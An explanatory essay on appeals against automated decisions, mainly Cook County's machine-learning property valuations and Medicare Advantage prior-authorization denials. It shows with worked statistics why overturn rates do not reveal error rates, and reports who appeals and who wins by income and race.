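# Who appeals automated decisions, who wins, and what this means for rights to contest AI assessments

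## What an automated determination is and how one is challenged

An automated determination is a finding about a person, a property or an item that comes wholly or largely from a model, formula or matching system and has consequences for somebody. Examples include a tax office's computed estimate of a house's value, an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment, a platform's finding that a video contains someone else's song, and a notice that a benefit claimant owes money. The usual protection against mistakes is an appeal, which here means any formal request to change a determination, whether it is called a dispute, a protest, a complaint or a review. In most systems the process starts only when the affected person appeals, so the value of this protection depends heavily on who appeals and what happens when they do.

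### One valuation, from data to bill

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes homes based on their estimated market value, and its assessor publishes both the valuation model and the rules for appeals. Suppose a home there has one bathroom, but the assessor's records show two.

The Cook County Assessor's Office's *model-res-avm* (2023) documents a machine-learning model that is trained on about 400,000 past sales and estimates prices for about 1.1 million homes, sold and unsold. Location accounts for most of the variation in value, but floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms are also important. Staff cannot easily check the number of bathrooms because they see only the outside of buildings and learn about interiors mainly from building permits. The office considers data-entry mistakes relatively rare, but some of the systems that update its records are slow or unreliable.

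Analysts then review the estimates neighbourhood by neighbourhood and correct individual ones, as the office explains in *How Residential Property Is Valued*. The office then mails each owner a notice listing the home's characteristics and initial value. An owner who reads the list closely may catch the error about the second bathroom. Since September 2025, an online tool, which the office introduced in *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025), has also shown owners the recorded details and the five sales that most influenced their estimate.

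The owner has 30 business days from the mailing to appeal, according to Cook County's *Appeals*. Filing is free and requires no lawyer, and the Cook County Assessor's Office says it can take as little as 20 minutes online. The owner sends dated photographs or other proof, and an analyst in the same office decides the appeal (an internal review). An owner who loses can go to the Board of Review, a separately elected panel of three commissioners (an external review), and from there to the state level.

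If the owner wins in time, that year's bill is based on the lower value. If the year's assessment is already final, the owner needs a "certificate of error". The office's guide, *What is a Certificate of Error*, specifies a separate request for each year affected. Under the *Official Appeal Rules of the Cook County Assessor*, the office cannot grant a certificate after the tax year closes, even if the owner asked before then. The rules also say that many corrections to a home's characteristics do not change its value, so an owner who gets the bathroom struck from the record may still pay the same tax.

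Axios' *The headache of appealing Cook County property tax assessments* (2023) describes a real case that went worse than this, that of its own reporter, whose tax bill had risen 71%. The office had valued the reporter's condominium without data on its bedrooms, bathrooms or floor area. It then denied the appeal, citing a comparable flat that had sold for more. County records placed that flat in a century-old building, but the building was 21 years old and the flat much larger. The reporter saw this evidence only through reporting; other owners have to file a public records request. Analysts spent an average of 7.5 minutes on each appeal. According to Axios' *How Cook County is trying to fix inaccurate property tax data* (2024), the correction took more than ten months. During that time the reporter paid thousands of dollars in extra tax, which the county then refunded.

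### Three kinds of error

The extra bathroom is an error in the input data: the model works as its designers intended, on a false fact.

A wrong model or rule produces a bad answer from correct facts. For example, the Cook County model has no usable measure of a building's condition. The Cook County Assessor's Office says the model may therefore significantly overvalue a run-down mansion in a good location.

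People can also misapply a correct output. Someone may split a sound estimate for a building between two tax parcels in the wrong proportions, or copy it onto the wrong record. More subtly, an organisation may use an output for something it cannot support, such as treating a score meant to flag files for closer review as the final decision.

People are well placed to notice input errors about themselves if someone shows them the inputs. Homeowners know how many bathrooms they have, but not what the records show about other people's homes, which can also affect the outcome. The Axios reporter lost because of a false entry about someone else's building, and a high sale price on a wrongly described house can raise the model's estimates for similar houses. Errors in the model are even harder to see from a single case. Each owner sees one figure that looks somewhat high, and the pattern appears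 only when someone compares the estimates for many properties with their sale prices.

Suspicion alone does not help much either. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes how twelve Houston teachers and their union challenged the use of a statistical performance measure to end contracts. They argued successfully in court that they could not meaningfully contest the results because the company behind the measure kept its code and method secret. A person can spot a misapplied output if they know what the output was for, but notices often leave that unclear.

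An unwelcome determination can be correct. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, report a distinction from the computer science literature between an appeal, which corrects a decision based on faulty or incomplete data, and "recourse", which tells the subject of a correct decision what they could change to get a different one. For example, a homeowner would appeal to have a nonexistent bathroom removed from the record, whereas removing a real bathroom from the house to get a different decision would be recourse.

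### Where a challenge can fail

The idea that most grievances end before any institution records them comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the process by which disputes emerge into "naming, blaming, claiming". In naming, a person recognises that an experience has injured them. In blaming, they hold somebody responsible and believe that something might be done about it. In claiming, they ask that party for a remedy. A dispute exists if the party refuses, or delays in a way that feels like refusal. In one example, a shipyard worker who had installed insulation for ten years took trouble with breathing for granted. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only after workers stopped regarding such trouble as normal.

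For automated determinations the sequence extends past the claim, and a wrong decision can drop out at six points:

1. The person is not told. Lyons and colleagues cite findings that US states using algorithms have sometimes failed to give notice that a decision existed.
2. The person does not see the error, because the notice omits the inputs or because the fault lies in the model.
3. The person does not file. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues summarise, 245 chose not to appeal against a platform's decision. Some did not know how, and some expected no reply.
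4. The person files but lacks evidence, or cannot get it before the deadline.
5. The person is right and loses anyway, as the Axios reporter did at first.
6. The person wins and gets no remedy. In one survey of 195 successful plaintiffs in Manhattan small claims courts in the 1970s, only half of those with a judgment managed to collect the money.

Losses at these six stages compound. If four in five wrongly decided cases got through each stage, only about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) would reach a remedy, even though no single stage would look especially bad.

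Felstiner and colleagues believed that most of the attrition comes early. Fee waivers, small claims courts and similar reforms help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that such reforms may widen inequality if it already affects who gets that far, but they did not measure this. They recognized that measurement is hard because researchers have to ask people about injuries they have not noticed, and asking changes what they notice. Documents sometimes avoid this problem, as when a researcher reads loan contracts to find the unfair ones. Automated determinations are promising because they usually leave a record that researchers can check against the facts. A drafter who shortens an appeal form may help people at the third stage, making a claim, but does nothing for people who dropped out at the first two.

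### Galanter's hypothesis about repeat players

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 paper by the law professor Marc Galanter, divides parties into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who handle many similar cases, have little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. It lists nine advantages of repeat play. Repeat players know what to expect and can build a record in advance. They have specialists at hand and low start-up costs for each new case, and they get to know the officials. They can accept some losses to get better results overall. They can also shape the rules by settling cases that might set a bad precedent and fighting those likely to set a good one.

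In an appeal against an automated determination, the body that issued it is nearly always a repeat player. Some appellants are too. An agent who contests hundreds of valuations a year gains skill, data and contacts that a homeowner never will. Galanter's categories do not simply track wealth. A wealthy criminal defendant may be a one-shotter, and Galanter pointed out that some destitute people are constantly in court and get little good from the experience. A taxpayer is not a pure one-shotter either, since another bill arrives next year, but most taxpayers can manage only one appeal, if any.

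Galanter called this conjecture. Later studies of American trial courts seem to fit it. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* summarizes them as finding that governments have generally done better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. But *A Classic at 25*, a commentary published for the article's anniversary, objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation. Governments and companies also have more money and can pick stronger cases, so experience may not explain their higher success rate.

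The argument is therefore best treated as a hypothesis with three parts: repeat appellants appeal more often, they win more often, and they still win more often when their cases are no stronger than other people's. Data on who wins can support the first two parts fairly easily, but the third requires comparing cases of similar strength.

### Four rates

Testing such claims requires four figures that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical system, 100 of 1,000 adverse determinations are wrong. Fifty people appeal, and reviewers change 20 determinations, all of which were wrong. The other 80 errors remain uncorrected.

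| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Share of adverse determinations that people appeal | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Overturn rate | Share of appeals that change the determination wholly or partly in the appellant's favour | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Error rate | Share of adverse determinations that were wrong, whether or not anyone appealed | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Correction rate | Share of wrong determinations that somebody puts right by any route | 20 of 100, or 20% |

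An agency can calculate the appeal rate and the overturn rate from its own files. The error rate and the correction rate also require knowledge of the cases that nobody appealed. The overturn rate is a poor substitute for the error rate because appellants are not a random sample. If 400 of the 1,000 determinations had been wrong instead of 100, the appeal and overturn rates could have been the same, but the correction rate would have been 5%. If the agency instead traced 40 more of the original 100 errors to one faulty data source and corrected them without an appeal, the correction rate would rise to 60%, but the appeal and overturn rates would not change.

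### Justice in the single case and quality control

Appeals can serve justice in a single case, by correcting the value on which an owner is taxed, and quality control, by revealing where the system goes wrong. Cook County pursues both aims. Its rules encourage owners to report errors in a property's recorded characteristics even when the value will not change, because accurate records improve later assessments.

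Appeals give a one-sided picture of assessment quality, though, because owners have no reason to report a mistake that saves them money. The Real Deal's *Cook County corrects tax roll error after $444M undervaluation* (2025) reported that at least 620 properties had the wrong class or too low a value in the 2023 tax year, and that the assessor had corrected 491 of them after an audit. Other taxpayers bear the cost of such errors. In the suburb of Lynwood, 84 properties accounted for $33 million in untaxed value, and The Real Deal (2024) cited a calculation that, without these errors, the owner of a $250,000 home might have had a bill about $230 lower. The error rate defined above excludes these undervaluations because they were not adverse to the owners who received them.

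The two aims can also conflict. When the Axios reporter asked why the analyst had not looked up the supposedly century-old building online, the assessor's chief of staff replied that the office would have to do the same for every property or for none. That answer is unsatisfying to an owner with a wrong bill, but it is understandable from an office that handles hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and owes all of them the same treatment.

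### What mixed systems can show

Most available data on appeals come from systems in which both software and staff contribute to decisions. In Cook County, for example, a model estimates a property's initial value, analysts adjust it, and an analyst decides any appeal. The county Assessor's Office uses comparable properties in appeals, whereas the model neither uses nor produces an explicit set of them. The outcome of an appeal therefore does not prove whether the model was right or wrong.

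Some findings should apply reasonably well to fully automated systems. Whether people open the notice, understand it, find time to respond and can afford help depends mostly on them and the notice, and much less on whether an analyst looked at the estimate first. Repeat appellants probably keep their advantages too, for similar reasons.

Error rates from mixed systems are hard to apply to fully automated ones, because staff remove some of the software's mistakes before anyone receives a notice and add some of their own. Overturn rates are also hard to apply, because they depend on a reviewer who can look at the facts afresh. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by algorithm would simply produce the same decision again. If the same model reviews the same record, only new facts from the appellant can change the result, and an error in the model will survive every appeal. Errors probably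 cluster differently too. An analyst's mistake in one file is little evidence about the next, but a fault in a model is likely to recur wherever the same circumstances do, so one successful appeal against a fully automated determination may be evidence about thousands of others.

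## Estimating how many decisions were wrong from appeal figures

Appeal figures from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare insurance for older Americans, illustrate how far an overturn rate can be from an error rate. Medicare Advantage insurers can require prior authorization, meaning they must approve certain kinds of care in advance. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness, injury or operation. In June 2024, the 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95%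 of those appealed.

The 95% figure applies only to the 18% of denials that people appealed, so it does not show that 95% of all denials were wrong.

### The range that the figures allow

Suppose that patients make 100,000 requests. At these rates, insurers deny 12,000, patients appeal 2,160 of the denials, and insurers overturn 2,052 and uphold 108. The other 9,840 denials stand without review. Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The error rate among all denials is then 17.1% (2,052 of 12,000) if every unappealed denial was right, and 99.1% (11,892 of 12,000) if every one was wrong.

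In general, with an appeal rate a and an overturn rate w, the error rate lies between

a·w and a·w + (1 − a).

The two limits differ by 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A different overturn rate moves the range up or down without changing its width. Even if the insurers had upheld every appealed denial, the error rate could have been as high as 82%.

Overturn rates are also a poor way to rank services. A companion report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that the same insurers in the same month overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Patients appealed about a third of those denials, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. The lower limits on the share of denials that were wrong are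 therefore about 12% and 14%, not far below the 17% for skilled nursing, although the overturn rates are less than half that of skilled nursing.

The skilled nursing report gives separate figures for naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group that other insurers also hire to process requests. It handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. These figures imply that naviHealth issued nearly three-fifths of all denials. Insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at the overall rate of 18%, between 17.5% and 99.5% of its denials were wrong.

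The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that insurers had initially denied medically necessary care to "some enrollees", and that the overturn rate raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. But its investigators said their data could not show whether denials were inappropriate, Healthcare Dive reported. LeadingAge, an association whose members run nursing homes, asked in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) why insurers are allowed to use contractors whose algorithms or AI tools "get the decision wrong with this level of frequency". This question treats the 97% as an error rate and attributes the errors to software, although the figures cover everything naviHealth denied, however it reached the decision.

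### How selective the appellants are

The range is wide because it allows for any pattern of appeals, including implausible ones in which every patient with a wrong denial appeals. A narrower estimate requires an assumption about how much more often people appeal wrong decisions than right ones.

Call that ratio k, and let r be the rate at which people appeal right decisions, so that they appeal wrong ones at the rate k·r. If a share e of all denials is wrong, wrong denials that come to appeal make up e·k·r of the total, and right ones make up (1 − e)·r. The overturn rate is the wrong denials' share of all appeals:

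w = e·k / (e·k + 1 − e)

The rate r has cancelled out. Solving for the error rate gives

e = w / (w + k(1 − w)).

An overturn rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that an appealed denial was wrong. If people appeal wrong denials k times as often as right ones, dividing those odds by k gives the odds for all denials. When k is 5, the odds are 3.8 to 1, which means about 79% of all denials were wrong.

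For the skilled nursing figures, each value of k also implies what share of wrong denials were appealed. If every wrong denial that is appealed gets overturned, this share is also the correction rate.

| k | Error rate | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of right denials appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 18% | 35% |
| 1 | 95% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 79% | 22% | 4% |
| 20 | 49% | 35% | 2% |
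| 92 | 17% | 100% | 1% |

The error rate equals the overturn rate only when k is 1, meaning patients are equally likely to appeal wrong and correct denials. The last row is the earlier lower limit, which applies if patients appealed every wrong denial.

There is reason to expect k to be above 1, because doctors and hospital staff can often tell a weak denial from a sound one and have little reason to spend time on hopeless appeals. But k could also be low, or even below 1. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) quotes an interview with Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher, who pointed out that older people with cognitive decline may be especially badly placed to appeal. Some of the patients who most clearly need care may therefore be among the least likely to contest a denial.

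An older audit gives a rough idea of how large k can be. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of denials from June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them. It estimated that 13% of prior authorization denials, and 18% of denials of payment for care already received, were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials of both kinds that people appealed in 2014–2016. Using this 75% in the formula, the 13% estimate gives a k of about 20 and the 18% estimate gives about 14.

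These values are only indicative. The audit and appeal figures come from different years, and the auditors judged the records that insurers held, whereas appellants can add new evidence. Some of the apparent selectivity may therefore reflect reversals unrelated to any error. The 13% also covers every type of care, so it is not an estimate for skilled nursing, where overturned denials alone made up 17.1% of the total. Still, the comparison shows that a 75% overturn rate can occur alongside an audited error rate below 20%.

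### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The same confusion affects one of the best-known claims about AI in health insurance. In November 2023, patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a naviHealth model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the model to override doctors despite knowing it had "a 90% error rate", and that the company counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. The claim still circulates. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to social media posts that presented it as breaking news.

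UnitedHealth denied both allegations in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. A spokesperson told Hilton (2025), in *Minnesota judge*, that all coverage decisions are made by medical directors, "not by AI", and that staff use the tool to suggest and plan care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claim continue. The judge has since ordered the company to disclose internal records about the algorithm, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

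For the 0.2%, the plaintiffs cite a study by the health policy organisation KFF of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans in 2021, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. The 90% appears to come from a later paragraph of the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, which states that patients get more than 90% of denials reversed through internal appeals or before federal administrative law judges. The plaintiffs say this "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it. UnitedHealth Group replied that the figure appears to come from market-wide data that include other companies' plans. So the "error rate" seems to be an overturn rate, and it may not be UnitedHealth's own.

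Even if both numbers were exactly right for nH Predict, they would barely narrow down its error rate. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would know whether the other 99,800 denials were right, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The formula gives 90% with k = 1, 31% with k = 20, and 8% with k = 100. When so few people appeal, a k of 100 requires only that about 2% of patients with wrong denials appeal and almost nobody else does.

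The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when an appeal reaches an administrative law judge, so that no patient completes the appeals process and gains the right to sue. If so, some reversals reflect the company's legal strategy and are weak evidence of whether the denial was right, which weakens the plaintiffs' own use of the 90% figure. However, a company may also give up because it knows it was wrong.

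The 2026 figures on naviHealth are better evidence than the two numbers in the lawsuit, since an 18% appeal rate is high enough for the overturned denials to set a useful lower limit on the error rate, if those denials were errors. But the figures do not confirm the plaintiffs' claim, because they cover requests for admission, whereas many of the plaintiffs lost coverage while already in a facility. They also do not separate the model's estimates from the decisions of naviHealth's staff.

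### Why court win rates do not settle the matter

Court statistics pose a similar problem. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes, because the parties settle some kinds of dispute more often than others. They also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about 50% of trials, whatever the legal standard. If that held for administrative appeals, we could learn nothing about the quality of the original decisions from an overturn rate.

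Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), explain the model using negligence cases. Imagine placing every dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The law sets a threshold on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. Both sides know the threshold, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, and each makes independent random errors. They use their estimates to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They then settle unless the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no payment would suit them both. The case goes to trial if

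P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J,

where P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake.

Suppose the plaintiff places the case one standard deviation further along the line than the defendant does. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the threshold, the plaintiff puts the chance of the plaintiff winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a difference of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff's estimate falls two standard deviations short of the threshold, the plaintiff puts that chance at 2.2% and the defendant at 0.1%, a difference of about 2 points. Priest and Klein put the right-hand side of the condition at about one-third, so the parties would take the close case to trial and settle the one-sided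 one. As both sides get better at predicting, the few cases that still go to trial cluster more closely around the threshold, with about half on each side.

The 50% prediction requires that both sides have the same amount at stake, predict outcomes very accurately, and settle whenever a settlement would leave both better off. Klerman and Lee find that the general point about selection has held up well in both theory and data, but that the 50% prediction has not. Nearly all studies that check find some other win rate. About two-thirds is a better estimate of the US settlement rate than the 99% that Priest and Klein inferred from a 1% trial rate, because judges dispose of many cases without a trial. A 99% settlement rate would have meant that parties predict outcomes very well.

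Selection can also favour weak cases. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files, including those from settled claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Doctors and their insurers presumably knew which claims they would lose and paid to settle them. An estimate of the frequency of medical errors based on trial verdicts would therefore have been too low.

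Cheap administrative appeals meet none of the three conditions. An insurer does not normally negotiate with a patient before an appeal. Defendants in court settle the strongest claims before trial, so those claims never count as plaintiff victories. An insurer concedes such claims during the internal appeal, by overturning its own denials. These reversals count toward the overturn rate and could alone push it far above 50%.

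The low cost of appealing matters too. If a trial cost no more than a settlement, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero, and the parties would go to trial whenever the plaintiff was even slightly more optimistic than the defendant. Since their errors are independent and equally spread, this would happen in half of all disputes, however strong or weak the case. Selection would no longer push the win rate towards 50%, and the cases that went to trial would be a random sample of disputes. They would still not be a random sample of determinations, because most people never start a dispute.

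Patients and insurers also have unequal stakes and information. One family in the nH Predict lawsuit says it paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a nursing facility after UnitedHealth ended coverage, a sum that matters far more to a household than to an insurer. Patients often don't know the criteria for approval, so they can't predict the result well. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers' overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, with no sign of a common tendency towards 50%. An overturn rate near 50% is therefore not evidence that a system is balanced.

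### Overturned decisions that were right, and upheld ones that were wrong

The calculations so far assume that appeals always reach the right answer. Insurers reject this. Their trade association, AHIP, told Connole that the 2026 reports ignored common reasons for a reversal, such as a doctor's office supplying information that was missing from the original request. A patient's condition can also change between the denial and the appeal. In either case, the insurer may have been right to refuse on the facts it had.

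The 2022 audit shows that this explanation is true in some cases but excuses insurers' errors in others. Sometimes the insurer asked for more documents, received none and denied the request, although the file already contained enough to justify the treatment. In one case, an insurer denied a request for Botox to treat incontinence, saying it lacked records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the request had included those records. An insurer might record the reversal of such a denial as "documents supplied on appeal", even though the denial was a mistake.

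An organisation may also overturn a decision because defending it costs more than giving in. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and overturned its denials in 99.7% of them. The company may have judged each appeal on its merits and found almost none of the contested denials defensible, or it may have approved whatever anyone appealed. In *95% of SNF Admit Denials by MA Plans Overturned* (Connole, 2026), Alicia Cantinieri, a consultant to nursing facilities, raised two possible explanations: missing documents and, more cynically, insurers denying requests in the expectation that most patients will not appeal. *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026) says that UnitedHealth did not comment on the reports when they came out. The overall overturn rate was 95%, so the other insurers together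 must also have overturned most of their appealed denials, about 92%.

Finally, reviewers make mistakes, and some of them favour the appellant. A sympathetic reviewer may approve care that the rules do not cover.

An upheld decision can be wrong for similar reasons. The appellant may lack evidence, or the reviewer may overlook it. A faulty rule causes more systematic errors. One insurer in the 2022 audit refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no such limit in Medicare's rules, and its physicians concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. A reviewer who applied the insurer's limit would have upheld the denial. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case also allege that reviewers made wrong decisions. One of them, Carol Clemens, lost her appeal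 to an independent reviewer and went home, where she had a fall and then a brain haemorrhage within about a week. This outcome does not prove that the decision was wrong.

If half of the overturned skilled nursing denials had been right when the insurers made them, the lower limit on the error rate would fall from 17.1% to about 8.6%. Counting wrongly upheld denials could raise the limit by at most 0.9 percentage points, because so few of these appeals failed. For long-term care hospitals, insurers upheld 64% of appealed denials, so counting the wrongly upheld ones could raise the limit by about 21 points.

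Yaver suggested to Connole that regulators require insurers to explain each reversal. If someone checked the explanations, this would help separate reversals due to mistakes from those due to late documents or changes in a patient's condition. It would give no information about denials that nobody appealed.

### Re-deciding a random sample

The direct way to estimate how many unappealed decisions were wrong is to have competent reviewers decide a random sample of them again. Because the sample is random, the estimate doesn't depend on knowing why some people appeal and others do not.

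The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in its 2022 audit, although it sampled from all denials, appealed or not. It drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from the nearly 283,000 that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week, and later removed 70 cases outside the study's scope. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each remaining case. If the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the records, and a panel of three physicians discussed the case if that physician thought the care was necessary or wanted a second opinion.

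The number of cases required is modest. For a simple random sample and 95% confidence, it is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error. If nobody knows the likely error rate, the safe choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

| Margin of error | Cases needed if the error rate is unknown | Cases needed if it is about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 |
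| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 |

The sample size needed barely depends on the total number of decisions. A margin of error of ±5 points requires sampling 370 of the 9,840 unappealed denials in the earlier example, and 385 if there were ten million.

Suppose reviewers re-decide 385 of those unappealed denials and find that 77, or 20%, were wrong. Adding the appealed cases gives an overall error rate of 0.171 + 0.82 × 0.20, or 33.5%, plus or minus about 3 points. Without the sample, the range was 17.1% to 99.1%. The sample would also give a k of about 38 and a correction rate of about 51%. This calculation still treats every overturned denial as an error, an assumption that a second, smaller sample of appealed cases would test.

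Comparing groups takes more reviews because each group needs its own sample. Estimating the error rate to within 5 percentage points for each of the 19 insurers could take 19 × 385, or 7,315, reviews. The same applies to an agency that wants to know whether its errors fall more heavily on poorer people. If errors are rare, a small sample may contain none. Reviewers who find no errors in 300 cases can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%.

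A larger sample does not make the reviewers more accurate. If 10% of decisions are wrong and reviewers misjudge 5% of cases in each direction, they will report an error rate of 14%, however many cases they review. For this reason, it is useful to have a panel for difficult cases, and reviewers should not know the original decision. The organisation must also decide in advance what counts as wrong. A denial can be right given the documents in the file but wrong given the patient's condition, so an audit should record the two judgments separately.

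The second question is harder to answer from records alone. The auditors in 2022 relied on records the insurers supplied. Such a review can catch a misread document or an invalid rule, but it will usually miss a false fact that the file repeats consistently, like the second bathroom in the Cook County example. To find such errors, reviewers have to contact the people or inspect the property in at least some of the sampled cases. According to LeadingAge, the HHS Office of Inspector General has since announced a review of a sample of case files on post-hospital care, which should give a better idea of how many of the skilled nursing denials were wrong.

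## Who appeals property tax valuations and who wins

Property valuations have one advantage over insurance denials for studying appeals, which is that some homes sell soon after they are valued and the sale price provides an independent check. Researchers can therefore examine whether the winners' homes had been overvalued, as well as who appeals and who wins. Much of the evidence comes from Cook County, where appeals are unusually common and reducing one owner's taxes raises other owners' taxes.

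### How a model values a home that has not sold

In mass appraisal, an assessor estimates the value of many properties at once from past sales and recorded features. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) reports that automated models are standard in larger jurisdictions because there are too many properties to inspect.

Cook County values homes with LightGBM, a machine-learning program that builds many decision trees. Each tree sorts homes into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area exceeds a certain size, and gives each group an estimate. The first tree makes a rough estimate of value, each later tree estimates the remaining error, and the final figure is the sum of all the trees' estimates. The Cook County Assessor's Office trains the model on nine years of sales, holding back the most recent 10% to test it. It then retrains the model on all the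 sales and estimates what each home would have sold for on 1 January of the assessment year. The office's *Finding comps* says that it also values condominiums with LightGBM and acknowledges that the outputs can be difficult to explain. Neither model covers commercial property.

Many errors come from features missing from the data. The office tracks about 40 characteristics of each home, but only about 25 are good enough to use. Condition is excluded because over 98% of properties have the same rating. Suppose two houses have identical records, but one is in poor repair and would sell for $180,000, while the other has been renovated and would sell for $220,000. The model will value both at about $200,000, which is 111% of the first home's market value and 91% of the second's.

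This percentage is called the assessment ratio. If cheap homes tend to have higher ratios than expensive ones, their owners pay tax at a higher effective rate, and the assessments are called regressive.

Location causes similar errors. Prices near the University of Chicago fall sharply within a few blocks, but models tend to smooth out such breaks. In New Trier, a township where the average home sold for about $1.2 million in 2021, cheaper homes rarely sell, so the model is more likely to overvalue them. Avenancio-León and Howard found that assessments across the United States accounted well for how a house's own features affect its market price, but responded too weakly to the features of its neighbourhood. This is possibly because assessors apply a single location adjustment to too large an area, which overvalues homes in its less desirable parts.

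Owners of cheaper homes in poorer areas should therefore have the most reason to appeal.

### Who filed in Cook County from 2021 to 2023

They appeal the least. The main evidence is *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025), a Cook County Treasurer's Office analysis of more than two million appeals. The study combines the records of the assessor and the Board of Review, and counts each property separately even if one filing covered many. It groups properties by the median household income and racial majority of their census tract, an area of about 4,000 people. It counts an appeal as successful if either body changed the value, though fewer than 0.03% of appeals led to an increase.

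The study covers one full cycle, in which the county reassessed Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. The assessor used the LightGBM model in all three years. Appeal rates here are shares of all valuations, because any owner may appeal, even if their valuation did not rise.

| Median household income of the area | Valuations appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All valuations changed on appeal | Rise in home tax bills due to appeals |
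|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11.0% | 38.2% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| $50,000–$74,999 | 19.4% | 35.7% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 25.5% | 37.8% | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 35.3% | 40.1% | 14.2% | 6.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 45.7% | 43.6% | 19.9% | 5.2% |

Homeowners in the richest areas were nearly five times as likely to get a valuation changed as those in the poorest (19.9% against 4.2%), almost entirely because they appealed more often. If owners in the poorest areas had won as often as those in the richest but filed no more appeals, their 4.2% would have risen only to 4.8%. If they had filed as often as those in the richest areas but won no more often than they did, it would have risen to 17.4%. That 17.4% may be too high, because the additional appeals might have been weaker.

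The gap widens in reassessment years. An appeal is most valuable then because a reduction normally lasts until the next reassessment, up to three years later. In those years, owners appealed 16.8% of valuations in the poorest areas and 70.8% in the richest. Within Chicago in 2021, the rate ranged from 3.4% in West Englewood, a poor and mostly Black area, to 96% in the Loop, the city's wealthy centre.

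Homeowners in Cook County's majority-white tracts appealed 35.5% of valuations, compared with 14.1% in majority-Latino tracts and 10.9% in majority-Black ones. Income explains part of this, because most of the county's poorer areas are mostly minority. But the Cook County Treasurer's Office found that owners in white areas still appealed far more often than those in Black or Latino areas with similar incomes. The outcomes of appeals differed much less than appeal rates. In reassessment years, 48% of appeals from white areas succeeded, 48% from Latino areas and 44% from Black areas. Appeals reduced the value of the appealed homes by an average of 7.0% in white areas and 7.5% in Black areas.

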